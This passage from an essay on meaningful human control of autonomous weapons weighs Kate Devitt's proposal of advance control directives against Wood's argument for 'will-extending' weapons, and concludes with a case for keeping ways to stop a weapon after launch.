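Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes putting such decisions into an *advance control directive*. Her model is the advance care directive, in which a patient records which treatments she wants if she can no longer decide for herself. A commander would sign a document stating what an autonomous system may do when events move too fast for people to follow or when it has no contact with them. The document would describe the system and its weaknesses, the conditions in which it may operate, the missions it may carry out, the risks the commander accepts and who is responsible for what.

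Before signing, the commander would rehearse with lawyers, engineers and other experts in simulations. These could slow down a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds, so that the commander can examine each step, or speed up an underwater patrol that lasts weeks. In the model's terms, the commander does most of the orientation and evaluation before the operation begins. The commander also has to consider what the system should not do, and when its inaction could cause harm, such as when an uncrewed vessel passes a stranded boat without helping.

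The medical precedent is discouraging. Devitt reports that advance care directives have helped some groups, such as patients with dementia, but that a large body of evidence shows no link between directives and the outcomes that matter. Patients and doctors struggle to foresee later situations, and the right treatment changes with the patient's condition. Devitt warns that armed forces should take this seriously, because war is at least as hard to predict.

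She sees one advantage in machines, that their functions can be limited and they cannot reconsider or depart from an agreement. This rigidity makes the commander's decision more binding, but it also removes a safeguard. A doctor who sees that a directive plainly doesn't fit the situation can stop and ask the family, whereas a machine will follow its instructions unless someone has foreseen the problem and programmed it when to stop. The analogy also has a moral weakness, since a patient accepts a risk to herself while a commander mainly accepts risks to other people.

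Devitt's proposal is most useful as a condition for using an autonomous system. If a commander cannot describe the situations in which the system may act, or if the experts keep finding exceptions, that is a good reason not to deploy it. The commander's signature proves little, because a busy officer can approve a 60-page directive as carelessly as they might approve a target. Devitt also writes that a commander who received only partial information could not take moral responsibility for the decision.

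### Wood's challenge

Wood rejects the view that meaningful human control requires a person to supervise each attack. He considers it a disguised ban on autonomous weapons, although Human Rights Watch, which supports the view, has openly called for a ban. He also points out that the requirement would prohibit defences such as Trophy, and that armies already use weapons nobody can control once fired or laid, such as artillery shells, self-guided missiles and anti-tank mines. A gunner is normally considered to control his gun even though he cannot call back the shell.

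In Wood's main example, an autonomous weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. The people who deploy it can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. They can also limit its range, its explosive power and the time before it switches itself off. He argues that if they know the weapon's weaknesses and choose these limits well, it carries out their will even though no one can intervene. He calls such systems "will-extending", in contrast to "will-offloading" ones. His argument excludes weapons that keep learning after launch, because their behaviour could go beyond what their users decided.

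This is a strong argument against requiring a human to be involved at the moment of every attack. A weapon that searches for tanks for one hour in an empty desert may be under more human control than attacks on a list of people whose names an officer approves in 20 seconds each. Before the weapon is used in the desert, someone has considered what it could mistake for a tank and removed most opportunities for that mistake.

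But Wood's standard for meaningful control is too easy to meet. He writes that a man who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control over his gun and merely uses it negligently. This standard is sensible for deciding whom to blame, but much less useful to the people the bullets might hit, who want to know whether anyone can prevent the harm. In Amoroso and Tamburrini's terms, Wood's kind of control ensures that someone can be held accountable, but it guards only against errors that people foresaw.

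Even the night-time limit could fail, because farmers often work after dark at harvest time to bring in the crop before it rains, and a combine harvester may be hard for the weapon to tell from a tank. A person watching a video feed might recognise the harvester within seconds, but she would then need a way to stop the weapon, which Wood's argument does not require.

Wood also assumes that states act in good faith, which is reasonable because no rule works on a state that ignores it. But people who mean well also loosen their own limits under pressure. According to the sources in Gaza, officers lowered Lavender's threshold when the list of targets ran short. A limit set in advance protects people only if the officers who want more targets cannot change it by themselves.

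Stopping a weapon also takes less time than choosing its target. An observer who sees a harvester in the field can call off the attack without identifying every other vehicle. So if a weapon has a reliable radio link and takes minutes to reach its target, its users need a good reason to leave out a way to stop it, even if they chose its limits carefully. They may have one if they are defending against a missile that arrives in seconds, or if the enemy jams the link.
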